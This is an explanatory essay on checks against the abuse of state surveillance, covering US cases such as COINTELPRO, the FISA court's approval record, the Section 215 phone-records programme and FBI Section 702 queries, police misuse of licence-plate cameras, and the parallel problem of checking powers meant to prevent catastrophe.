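# Safeguards against the abuse of state surveillance and of powers to prevent catastrophe

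## How surveillance is checked, and why powers to prevent catastrophe raise the same problem

State surveillance is the monitoring of people's communications, movements or records by police forces, intelligence services and other public bodies. Governments use it to solve crimes, catch spies and learn of attacks before they happen. Most surveillance has to be kept secret from the people being watched, because a suspect who knows about a wiretap will stop using the phone. This secrecy also makes surveillance easy to abuse, since people can't complain about a search they don't know about. Democracies therefore use other safeguards. Judges approve searches in advance, outside inspectors read the files, agencies publish figures on their surveillance, and some powers lapse unless the legislature renews them.

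Governments also have powers to guard against much larger dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and some writers want those powers to grow. These powers need checks for much the same reasons that surveillance does. This section starts with surveillance because courts and legislatures have had more practice checking it.

### How a state obtains information

Suppose Maria, who lives in Ohio, phones her brother in Lisbon one evening to tell him about a hospital appointment. The next morning she drives to the hospital with her phone in her bag.

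A state has three main ways of learning about this. It can intercept the call by copying the signal as it passes through a cable. It can order Maria's telephone company to hand over records, such as a list of her calls. Or it can buy information from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. An app on Maria's phone may pass her location to a broker, which will sell it to almost anyone.

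Buying data is the least familiar of these routes and the most loosely regulated. ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, contrasts it with getting records from a phone company. Since the Supreme Court decided Carpenter v. United States in 2018, police who want a phone company's record of one person's movements over time have generally needed a warrant based on *probable cause*, meaning facts that make it reasonable to believe the search will find what the law allows the state to look for. Yet brokers openly sell the same kind of record on millions of Americans, and agencies may buy it as publicly available information. The Defense Intelligence Agency, a military agency that receives such data, told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for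 purchases. It kept American locations in a separate database and, over two and a half years, gave its staff permission to search that database five times. No judge required these limits, so the agency could also drop them.

What Maria says to her brother is the *content* of the call. The two telephone numbers, the time and the length of the call are *metadata*, information about a communication. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights was not persuaded that metadata are less private than content, as governments had long treated them. Content may be encrypted or dull, while metadata show who spoke to whom and from where, and in large quantities they allow an analyst to map a person's whole social circle. In Maria's case, an analyst could work out most of what was happening from a call to a cancer ward, a call to Lisbon ten minutes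 later and a phone that is at the hospital every second Tuesday. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that details in purchased data can also become sensitive in combination, even when each looks harmless alone.

In *targeted collection*, an agency chooses a person, such as Maria, and gathers her calls. If it has chosen her brother and collects what Maria says because she called him, that is *incidental collection*, and nobody needed a reason to suspect her. In *bulk collection*, the agency gathers data on many people without first choosing whom to target. It might store everything that crosses the cable to Lisbon and decide later what to look for. An analyst then runs a *query*, a search of data the agency already holds.

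The boundary between targeted and bulk collection is less firm than official language suggests. Under a US presidential directive of 2014, collection counted as targeted if the agency used any search term, even one as broad as "Syria". The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) proposed a more sensible test, under which collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, though its committee conceded that "significant" is also vague. David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, argued that a power can be a bulk power even when a private company stores the data, in a passage that the EU rights agency reprinted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*.

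The British government and the European court also disagreed about when the intrusion begins. The government argued that a person's privacy is not meaningfully affected until someone selects her messages for examination. The court described an intrusion that grows at each stage, from interception and storage, through automated searching, to an analyst's reading and finally the sharing of results. The timing matters in practice because targeted collection requires a decision about Maria before anyone gathers her calls, while bulk collection leaves that decision until someone queries the data. A judge who approved the tap on the cable has therefore decided nothing about Maria in particular.

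### Permission, inspection and publicity

A *warrant* is a judge's permission for a particular search or interception, given in advance after the judge has seen reasons for it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that presidents could not order wiretaps against domestic threats without a judge's approval, although they had done so for more than a quarter of a century. The European court also regards judges as the best guarantee of independence, because the person under surveillance cannot take part in the proceedings.

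The weak point of judicial approval is that the surveillance target is absent, so the judge sees little beyond the agency's application and hears no one argue against it. Refusals can be very rare. The US Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that federal and state judges received 553 applications for law-enforcement surveillance in 1979 and denied none. The judges may have approved whatever they were sent, or the police may have learnt which applications would fail and not filed them. One judge whom the EU rights agency interviewed for *Surveillance by intelligence services* hoped for the latter, calling it ideal "to never have to say 'no'" because the services would already know their limits. The refusal rate can't show which explanation is right, so someone who knows enough about the technology to follow the applications has to read them.

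An *oversight body* is an institution outside the surveilling agency that can inspect what the agency does, report on it, and in some cases stop it. Because it works during and after the surveillance, it can see things that no judge sees in advance, such as which queries analysts ran and what reasons they entered, but only if somebody kept a record. The National Research Council described a system that keeps the data behind a software gate, which refuses forbidden queries and records every query in a log that nobody can alter. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, were already reviewing query logs by hand, and the Council's committee called their work thorough. But the queries were mostly secret, and outsiders had to rely on the agency's own account of them.

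Inspection often fails after the inspectors have found a problem, because little is done about it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013), which is an internal watchdog and not a full oversight body, told a senator that it had substantiated 12 cases of intentional misuse since 2003. In nearly every case, the agency let the workers retire before it could punish them, according to the Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013).

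A *transparency duty* is a legal obligation to publish figures, rules or court opinions, or to tell people that the state watched them. It mostly takes effect after the surveillance has happened, and the public sees only what the agency releases. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the US government had 349,823 targets in 2025 under Section 702, a power to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. That year it gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it meant to use material from foreign-intelligence surveillance. Much of the gap exists because most targets will never face an American court, but the result is still that almost nobody learns of the surveillance in a way that would let them challenge it.

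Public logs of police searches can expose abuse if they are detailed enough. Flock Safety, a US company, runs roadside cameras that read licence plates, and police can search the images for up to 30 days. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026), the case against one officer began when a private citizen looked up a licence plate on a website that republishes police search logs. The officer had searched for that plate, which belonged to his girlfriend's former partner, 55 times in two months. Investigators then found 124 searches for the girlfriend's own plate. He had entered only the word "investigation" as his reason each time, and the police department had not noticed any of the searches. Flock has since begun to redact which officer searched and what they searched for, so the same lookup would now find nothing.

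### Expiry dates and deletion

A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and the legislature can widen or narrow the power when it does. The US Congress has attached a sunset clause to Section 702 from the start. When Congress renewed the power for two years in April 2024, it tightened the rules under which the FBI may search the data for information about Americans, but it also added the international drug trade to the purposes for which agencies may collect data.

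Deletion rules limit the data agencies hold rather than their powers. The European court requires any interception law to include rules on erasure, and US rules usually require agencies to destroy what they have collected after a certain time. Unlike every other safeguard, deletion does not depend on the good faith of whoever comes to office later. But it can also destroy information that investigators later need. The National Research Council committee concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past. If Maria's brother turns out next year to be working for a foreign spy service, records of earlier calls will help only if somebody kept them.

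### Three kinds of abuse

Misuse by individual officials is the best-documented kind of abuse. US intelligence staff call the most common form LOVEINT, the use of spying tools on actual or hoped-for romantic partners. Local police have done the same with licence-plate cameras. Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026) reported in July that the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, had identified at least 24 such cases in two years, nearly all ending in criminal charges and the loss of a job. By August, the firm's running tally, Ingraham's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), put the number at "dozens". The accused include the officer whom the Milwaukee police assigned to investigate that city's case.

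*Function creep* is the use of a power or a dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Towns installed license plate readers to solve crimes, and Mother Jones reports that police have since used them to pursue immigrants without warrants and to track people who cross state lines for an abortion. Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), adds that the change is hard to see while it is happening. Each new use looks like a small extension of the last, and people notice only afterwards that the system has become different in kind. People can therefore disagree about whether a given case counts as function creep.

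Political abuse occurs when rulers use the system against their opponents. The ODNI advisers pointed out that commercially available phone data could identify every person who attended a protest. The European court warned of the same danger when it said that secret surveillance may destroy democratic processes "under the cloak of defending them".

A check that catches an officer who uses surveillance to stalk someone may do nothing to stop a government that abuses it. The officer acts against his employer's wishes, so the employer has good reason to help catch him. In August 2026 an automated audit tool that looks for abnormal use flagged a Kentucky officer who, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, had run 2,048 searches for his former partner's vehicles under the pretext of a drug investigation. He was in custody a day later. When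 leaders order the abuse, many officers run the searches and all enter the reason their superiors supplied. The audit then finds nothing abnormal, and any complaint goes to the people who gave the order.

The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, was accused of searching some 600 times for the license plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter. Attack of the Fanboy's *A Georgia police chief allegedly tracked his ex-girlfriend's license plate 600 times*, which retells a Washington Post investigation, says that the former girlfriend learned the extent of the searches from published logs and that a state agency, not the town, arrested him. He died before the case came to trial.

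The CIA's guidelines forbid it to act for the purpose of affecting politics in the United States. But those guidelines rest in part on an executive order, which a president can rewrite, and on the approval of an attorney general whom the president appoints. The useful checks against political abuse are those the ruler does not control, such as a court whose judges have secure tenure, a legislature in which the opposition can see the files, or the destruction of data by an earlier government.

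### Powers against catastrophe

A *catastrophic-risk power* is an authority or capability that a state or international body holds to prevent or respond to an event that could kill a large part of humanity or of a population. Examples include emergency health orders, weapons inspections and the ability to deflect an asteroid. Some people would add control over who may build the most capable AI systems.

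The usual checks on surveillance work poorly for powers to prevent catastrophe. A warrant presupposes a suspect, but before a catastrophe there may be no suspect and no time to go to a judge. The European court has observed that "reasonable suspicion" is of limited use for bulk interception, which is meant to prevent harm rather than investigate a known offence. Sunset clauses are difficult to apply because a legislature deciding whether to renew a power cannot easily tell whether it prevented a catastrophe or there was never a danger, since nothing happens in either case.

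The main worry is that a power strong enough to stop a catastrophe may also be strong enough to entrench whoever holds it. To find any small group preparing a deadly weapon, anywhere, and stop it in time, a state would need to see much of what people do and act on it quickly, with few others able to object. The same state could find and stop people organising to vote out its government, and could describe them as part of the danger. Because the danger is lasting, there would always be a reason to keep the power. Those who favour such powers reply that a world without them remains exposed to the catastrophe. This disagreement is sharpest over the philosophical case for universal surveillance.

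Five questions apply to any of these powers, whether the object is a telephone record or an asteroid:

1. Who authorises its use, and does that person answer to whoever wants to use it?
2. Who inspects what happens afterwards, and can they stop it?
3. What does the public learn, and in how much detail?
4. What prevents a change of purpose?
5. How can the power be withdrawn, and by whom, if its holder would like to keep it?

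## The secret US surveillance court and the phone-records programme

The United States has a special court for intelligence wiretaps because its agencies abused their powers when they didn't need a judge's permission. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. In its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the committee asked how people could keep their fundamental liberties while the government tried to protect them. Congress created the court two years later as part of its answer, and this worked reasonably well until the NSA began to collect the phone records of almost everyone.

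### From COINTELPRO to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was a set of secret FBI campaigns that ran from 1956 to 1971 against the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, black nationalists and the student left. The Church Committee's staff called the name a misnomer in *COINTELPRO* (1976), because little of the work involved foreign spies. To break up these groups, agents sent anonymous letters to wreck marriages, tried to get people fired and spread false rumours that loyal members were police informers. The staff found that the bureau aimed to protect national security and prevent violence, but also to preserve the existing social and political order.

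The FBI applied its categories loosely. Its list of black nationalist "hate groups" included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent civil rights organisation. The bureau had watched the group almost from its founding in 1957, on the grounds that communists had infiltrated the movement. After the March on Washington in 1963, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, singled out King himself. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, approved a wiretap that autumn. Agents also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 the bureau posted him a tape of the recordings with an anonymous letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself. An inquiry into communist influence had become a collection of material about a political leader's private life. Kennedy's approval did not prevent this, since he belonged to the same administration as the people asking for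 it.

Burglars, rather than an inspector, uncovered COINTELPRO. In March 1971 they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they found to newspapers. Hoover shut the programme down within weeks.

The Supreme Court's 1972 ruling on domestic wiretaps left open whether a president needed a judge's approval to watch foreign powers and the people working for them. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let the government keep wiretapping suspected spies in secret but required it to persuade a judge first. These judges sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which now has eleven members. The chief justice of the Supreme Court picks them from among serving federal district judges.

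### How an application becomes an order

Suppose the FBI suspects that an engineer in Chicago is working for a foreign intelligence service and wants to tap his phone. An agent sets out the facts and a Justice Department lawyer drafts the application. Before the government files the final version, a senior national security official, often the FBI director, must certify that the wiretap is meant to collect foreign intelligence, and the attorney general or a deputy must approve the application.

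According to ODNI, the judge must find probable cause that the engineer is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that he is using, or about to use, the phone in question. In a criminal case, the judge would instead ask whether the tap was likely to produce evidence of a crime. The application must also include *minimisation procedures*, which are rules limiting what the agency may keep and share about Americans.

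Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, explained the next steps to the Senate in July 2013. According to Walton (2013), the government submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's own lawyers reads it, usually phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for that week's duty judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer passes it on to the government, which can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the request. If the government files a final version, the judge may still shorten the surveillance or order the government to report back on it.

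As with an ordinary search warrant, nobody argues the engineer's side before the judge. But people searched by the police usually find out and can contest the search at trial, while most FISA targets never find out. A company that receives an order can object, though by July 2013 Walton knew of only one that had contested the substance of a government directive. That company, Yahoo, refused to comply in 2007, argued its case before the court and lost.

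Appeals go to a separate three-judge court of review and from there to the Supreme Court. The government is normally the only party, so normally only it can appeal. In 2002 it appealed after the surveillance court imposed changes on two applications, and the court of review ordered the lower court to grant both as submitted.

An order against an American generally lasts no more than 90 days, and each renewal needs a new application. Since 2024 the same judge must generally hear every extension, and the government must disclose any facts it knows that might clear the target. The disclosure rule addresses omissions that a judge can't detect by reading an application carefully. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had left out facts that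 undercut its case.

### What the approval figures show

From 1979 to 2002 the government submitted about 15,000 applications to the court for wiretaps and physical searches. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table kept by a US privacy group, lists no rejections in those years. The court refused four applications in 2003 and only a handful over the next decade, but refusals seem to rise sharply after 2015.

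| Year | Applications | Changed by the court | Refused in whole or part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 199 | 0 | 0 | EPIC |
| 2003 | 1,727 | 79 | 4 | EPIC |
| 2012 | 1,789 | 40 | 0 | EPIC |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 71 | EPIC |
| 2023 | 363 | 78 | 14 | EPIC |
| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 18 | Courts' count |

Most of the jump comes from a change in counting. The older figures cover only final applications, which the government files after it has heard what the judge thinks. The newer ones also cover what happened to drafts. A report to Congress by the Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. By the department's count, the government filed 250 final applications that included wiretaps, and the court approved all of them, changing eight. By the courts' count, the judges granted 157 of 257 draft applications as proposed, changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.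 The approval rate for 2025 is therefore 100% for final applications, or 61% for drafts if only those granted as proposed are counted.

Walton (2013) had made this argument before better figures were available, reporting in a second letter that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months. He conceded that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantive and whether the court had caused it. He also pointed out that ordinary judges refused criminal wiretap requests even less often, turning down five of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012.

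These numbers show that somebody reads the applications and sends many back, so the court is not a rubber stamp, but it may still be easy to persuade. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, noted that the same correspondence could support a less flattering view, since court staff met government lawyers as often as two or three times a week. A staff lawyer who explains what is missing from a weak application may be protecting the target or helping the government get its order. The changes can also be small, such as a shorter term or an extra report. An outsider would need the drafts to tell how much a review protected the target, and those are secret.

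### How everyone's phone records became "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI ask the court for orders to produce business records. The government needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation, such as one into terrorism. It did not need probable cause.

The NSA was already collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by then. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, the programme began after the attacks on the president's authority alone. The government first asked the surveillance court to approve it under Section 215 in 2006. The court agreed on 24 May, and many different judges renewed the order about every 90 days. Each day, phone companies had to hand over the metadata, but not the content, of all their customers'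 calls.

The government argued that the whole archive of call records was relevant, even though almost everything in it concerned people whom nobody suspected. Its reasoning was that investigators wanted to find the unknown contacts of known terrorists, couldn't tell in advance which records would reveal a contact, and could find one by searching only if the archive was complete. The trouble with this argument is that it would work equally well for bank transfers, hotel bookings or any other records in which a search might one day find something.

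In a secret order of 2 March 2009, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) wrote that the lack of any link between most of the records and an investigation would ordinarily be enough to refuse the application. It had approved the programme because the government had sworn that the archive was vital and had promised strict limits on searching it. An analyst could start a query only from a phone number for which the NSA had facts supporting a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. This is a lower standard than probable cause, and the NSA itself decided whether a number met it.

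Starting from an approved number, the analyst could at that time follow phone links up to three steps out. Suppose a suspect phones a garage in Ohio, Maria phones the same garage about her car, and she also phones her brother in Lisbon. The garage is one step away, Maria is two, and her brother is three. None of them has done anything wrong, but their calls may now come up in a terrorism inquiry. Only the suspicion rule kept analysts from browsing the whole country's records, so the programme's legality depended on the NSA obeying it.

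### The violations of 2009

The NSA had broken the rule every day since the programme began. It kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a computer compared the list with each day's incoming records. In January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them, about one in nine, had met the standard of suspicion.

The agency had also told the court the opposite. Its first report, in August 2006, described an alert list of 3,980 numbers and gave the impression that all the foreign ones had passed the test. Every later report gave a similar description. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected him. Officials later said that some staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data and not records that had just arrived. Walton, who wrote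 the order, found this reading hard to believe, since it would have let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also ran searches using 2,373 foreign numbers without the required finding, not realising that they were searching the phone archive. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the archive. Between December and January two analysts nonetheless ran searches using 280 more unapproved numbers. In February the agency discovered that searches by another of its tools had been breaking the rule since 2006. It admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Walton concluded that the safeguards had been violated so often that they had "never functioned effectively".

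The judge let the collection continue because officials insisted it was vital, but he barred analysts from the archive unless the court approved each query. He made an exception for imminent threats to life, and the government had to report any such query by the end of the next business day. Later that year, after the NSA had reviewed its systems, the court allowed the agency to approve its own queries again.

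The agencies' official summary of these events, reposted by PogoWasRight, describes the violations as incidents that the government identified and reported itself. That is fair, since Walton had no inspectors of his own and would probably have learnt nothing without those reports. The NSA's director also ordered the wider review that found further violations, and the order describes confusion and carelessness, not spying on anyone's enemies. But a court that relies on an agency's own account will be misled for as long as the agency misunderstands what it is doing, which in this case was more than two years.

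### What the leak set in motion

In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the court's orders to a phone company. The newspaper got the order from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. *Wake-Up Call* (2015), an account of the later litigation by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, dates public awareness of the programme to that article.

Courts other than the secret one could now consider the question. Months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a different surveillance power because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that anyone was watching them. Customers of the phone company named in the leaked order didn't have this problem. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued, the appeals judges observed that the plaintiffs "need not speculate" about whether the government had their records, a line highlighted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215*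 (2015).

In 2013 the trial judge in *ACLU v. Clapper* sided with the government, holding that the programme violated neither free speech nor the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches (ZwillGen, *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds PATRIOT Act Authority*, 2015). On 7 May 2015 three appeals judges unanimously reversed him on narrower grounds, finding the government's reading of "relevant" to be "unprecedented and unwarranted" (The Intercept, 2015). They left the constitutional question open and did not order the NSA to stop (summary in Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015).

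The secret court had been approving that reading for nine years. EPIC's figures show that in 2012 it changed 200 of the 212 applications for business records that it received. Yet it kept renewing the phone-records orders, and no judge on the court wrote or published a full explanation of why Section 215 allowed the programme until after the leak. A judge can repeatedly correct the details of an application and still accept a mistaken premise if nobody is there to argue against it.

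Congress also had a check, because Section 215 had a sunset clause and would expire unless renewed. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011. The intelligence committees knew about the phone records, but many other members did not, and those who knew could not discuss them in public. The clause had a very different effect in 2015, when Section 215 was due to lapse on 1 June, three and a half weeks after the appeals ruling. By then every member knew how the power was being used.

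The safeguards inside the system worked before the leak, but they only addressed whether the NSA was following its rules. An open court and Congress were able to consider whether the programme should exist because Snowden broke the law by revealing it. The leak also did harm. Snowden took many documents unrelated to Americans' phone records, including some about spying on foreign governments, and intelligence officials said that their targets had changed how they communicated as a result. A system that relies on leaks has no control over what is disclosed. Still, it's hard to see what else would have ended the programme when it did.

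### Was the programme useful?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch that has since lost its quorum, reviewed the programme after the leak, with access to classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) states that the board had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Three of the five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end.

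The government already knew some of this from a 2009 exchange with Walton that stayed secret for more than four years. The NSA had defended the archive by citing 275 reports to the FBI, which named 2,549 phone numbers and led to three preliminary investigations. Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation was not particularly significant in itself, and asked for a proper account of the programme's value.

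The agencies' best argument was that an archive lets analysts search past calls, for example to find the phone a terrorist used before switching to a new one. Officials often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned a known safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA picked up the calls but did not realise that they came from inside the United States, and officials argued that it could have found this out from an archive of American call records. The board's majority answered that the government could have traced the calls with the targeted powers it already had.

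Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. Brand thought the programme should not be judged only by the plots it had stopped, since it could also quickly show that a foreign plot had no American contacts, and might be useful in a future emergency. Both thought the government's reading of the law was at least reasonable, given how many judges had accepted it.

The dissenters were right that seven years without a success doesn't prove a tool useless, particularly against rare attacks. But the same argument could be made for almost any archive of personal data. The government had told the court that this one was already vital, and on the evidence the board saw, that claim was wrong.

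### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress let Section 215 lapse for a day and then, on 2 June 2015, passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The law ended the bulk collection of phone records after a six-month transition. From then on the phone companies kept the data, and the government had to base each request on a *specific selection term*, such as a person, an account or a device.

The act also requires the judges to appoint an outside expert, called an *amicus curiae* (Latin for "friend of the court"), when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless they find this inappropriate. Someone in that role could have contested the meaning of "relevant" in 2006. But the experts advise the court and don't represent the target, and the judges decide whether a question is new. In 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the surveillance courts made seven such appointments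 and never found one inappropriate. Some were probably for the yearly approval of Section 702, which since April 2024 has also generally required an amicus. The surveillance court received 352 other applications that year, so in the great majority of cases the judge still heard only from the government.

The government must also release any opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, with secret passages removed. Since 2024 it has had 180 days to complete the review. This reform most directly addresses what went wrong, because the appeals court rejected a legal theory that few people outside the government had been able to read. The executive branch still decides which passages stay secret.

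Section 215 expired for good in March 2020, except for investigations already under way, and an older, narrower law replaced it. In 2025 the government made three applications for business records. Two did not specifically identify an individual, an account or a personal device, which the law permits if they use another specific term, such as an address. According to ODNI, the records collected under such orders that year contained 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, up from 63,260 the year before.

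## Section 702: searching Americans' messages without a warrant

The surveillance court ordinarily requires probable cause for each person the government wants to wiretap. Section 702 of FISA dropped that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. Congress passed it in 2008 to legalise a wiretapping programme that had begun in the years after September 11, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) recounts. The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, but its databases still hold messages between Americans and targeted foreigners. The FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can search those messages by an American's name without asking a judge.

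For almost two decades, critics in both parties have wanted such searches to require a judge's approval, but Congress has never required it. The law lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026, partly because of this dispute, although the collection continues.

### From the yearly certification to the search

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court *certifications*, which describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. In 2025 the court approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, for the first time, the drug trade. The agencies attach their rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching what they collect. A judge checks these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and considers how well the agencies have followed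 earlier rules. According to ODNI, the court refused the first drug certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not state explicitly that information about an American must be necessary for foreign intelligence, not just related to it. The court approved a corrected version seven weeks later.

No judge approves individual targets. If Maria's brother in Lisbon is a Portuguese citizen who works for the foreign ministry, an NSA analyst may decide that his email account is likely to contain foreign intelligence. The analyst has to write down why, and Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards. Nobody has to suspect the brother of wrongdoing. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. Only 606 people or groups were targets of individual FISA orders based on probable cause.

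The government then sends a *directive* ordering the company that runs the brother's email account to hand over his messages. The company can contest the directive before the surveillance court, which can also enforce it. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to almost any business with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the online community anoni.net, points out that a company can't hand over the content of messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt, though it may still have records of who contacted whom.

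The NSA receives Maria's emails to her brother along with the rest. This is called incidental collection, and everyone involved expects it. If the NSA writes an intelligence report based on the emails, it normally replaces her name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", but the emails stay in the database.

Months later, an FBI agent may search the system for Maria's name or email address. The agent must have grounds to think the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence, write down his reasons, and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. He never has to explain his interest in Maria to a judge, but the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days.

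The warrant dispute concerns only this last step. A warrant rule would not change how the government collects her brother's email, and an analyst could still search for him without a judge's permission.

### The FBI's record

For years, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in searches by default, so an agent who looked up a name could search Americans' intercepted messages without choosing to. The surveillance court described the results in an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step's opinion piece in favour of a warrant, reports that the court had counted more than 278,000 improper searches. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the court as calling the violations "persistent and widespread".

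FBI agents searched Section 702 data for people arrested during the George Floyd protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. One search covered 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. The FBI said a foreign government might be trying to influence the campaign, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign link to justify a search.

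The searches covered both the protesters and the Capitol rioters, so this record doesn't show a plot against one side of politics. Many seem to have been run by agents who misunderstood the rule, or who had a list of names and found it easy to search them all. But the donor search shows that little prevented an agent with a hunch from searching for the private messages of thousands of people involved in an election.

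The FBI tightened its rules, and agents now have to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The other three agencies together used 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, the 2024 law that renewed Section 702, wrote most of the FBI's new rules into statute. It also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or when prosecutors must look for material they may have to give a defendant. Searches under the second exception rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the number depends on which court cases are under way and can vary widely.

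### Searches that nobody counted

The FBI's figure for 2024 is too low by an unknown amount. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant, reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that Justice Department overseers learnt in August 2024 that the bureau was using a tool that let agents search for Americans without leaving the required records. An agent would first pull up the messages of a foreign target, such as Maria's brother, which requires no special approval. The tool, called a "participants filter", then let the agent pick out Maria from the people who had been in touch with her brother and read only her messages. Because the FBI did not count this as a search for an American, agents gave no reasons, no supervisor approved it and no auditor checked it.

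An agent who filters the brother's mailbox for Maria's emails because he is interested in her is doing what Congress wrote the 2024 rules to control, although there is a case for treating the filter differently from a search for her name. An agent who may read the whole mailbox will come across her emails anyway, and people routinely sort mailboxes by sender. The filter also reaches only her exchanges with that target, whereas a search for her name covers every target's messages.

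The Justice Department told the court about the tool in February 2025, and the FBI switched it off the next month. The FBI later restored it with changes the Justice Department had approved, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's reporting. The Brennan Center, relying on American newspapers, describes a second, similar tool at the FBI and reports that the NSA and the CIA have used such tools too. If so, the official counts for 2025 are also incomplete.

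The court ruled on the filters on 17 March 2026. Its opinion is still secret, so the public has only leaks, official talking points and hints from senators. The New York Times reported that the judge had ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. In the judge's view, narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American amounts to searching for that American. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) repeats this account but notes that the outlet could not confirm it. The judge still approved another year of collection.

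The government's talking points are much milder. They mention an approach to certain technical capabilities that "could present deficiencies" (quoted in Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power*, 2026). Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee who has long campaigned for a warrant rule, told his colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). There are no public figures on how often agents used the filters or whom they picked out, and both would be needed to choose between these descriptions. The Justice Department has appealed, and no outcome is public.

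The missing records also undermine the FBI's claims about compliance. According to a government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling, 98.9% of the bureau's searches for Americans followed the rules. That rate would mean about 80 improper searches among the 7,413 made in 2025, far fewer than the earlier 278,000. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, has told Congress that the rate is over 99% and that his staff now run a "continuous double audit". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Jake Laperruque objects that an audit can't cover searches nobody logged. He is right, however careful the auditors are. The true rate could still be high, since most filter searches may have had a good reason, but nobody can work it out from the official figures.

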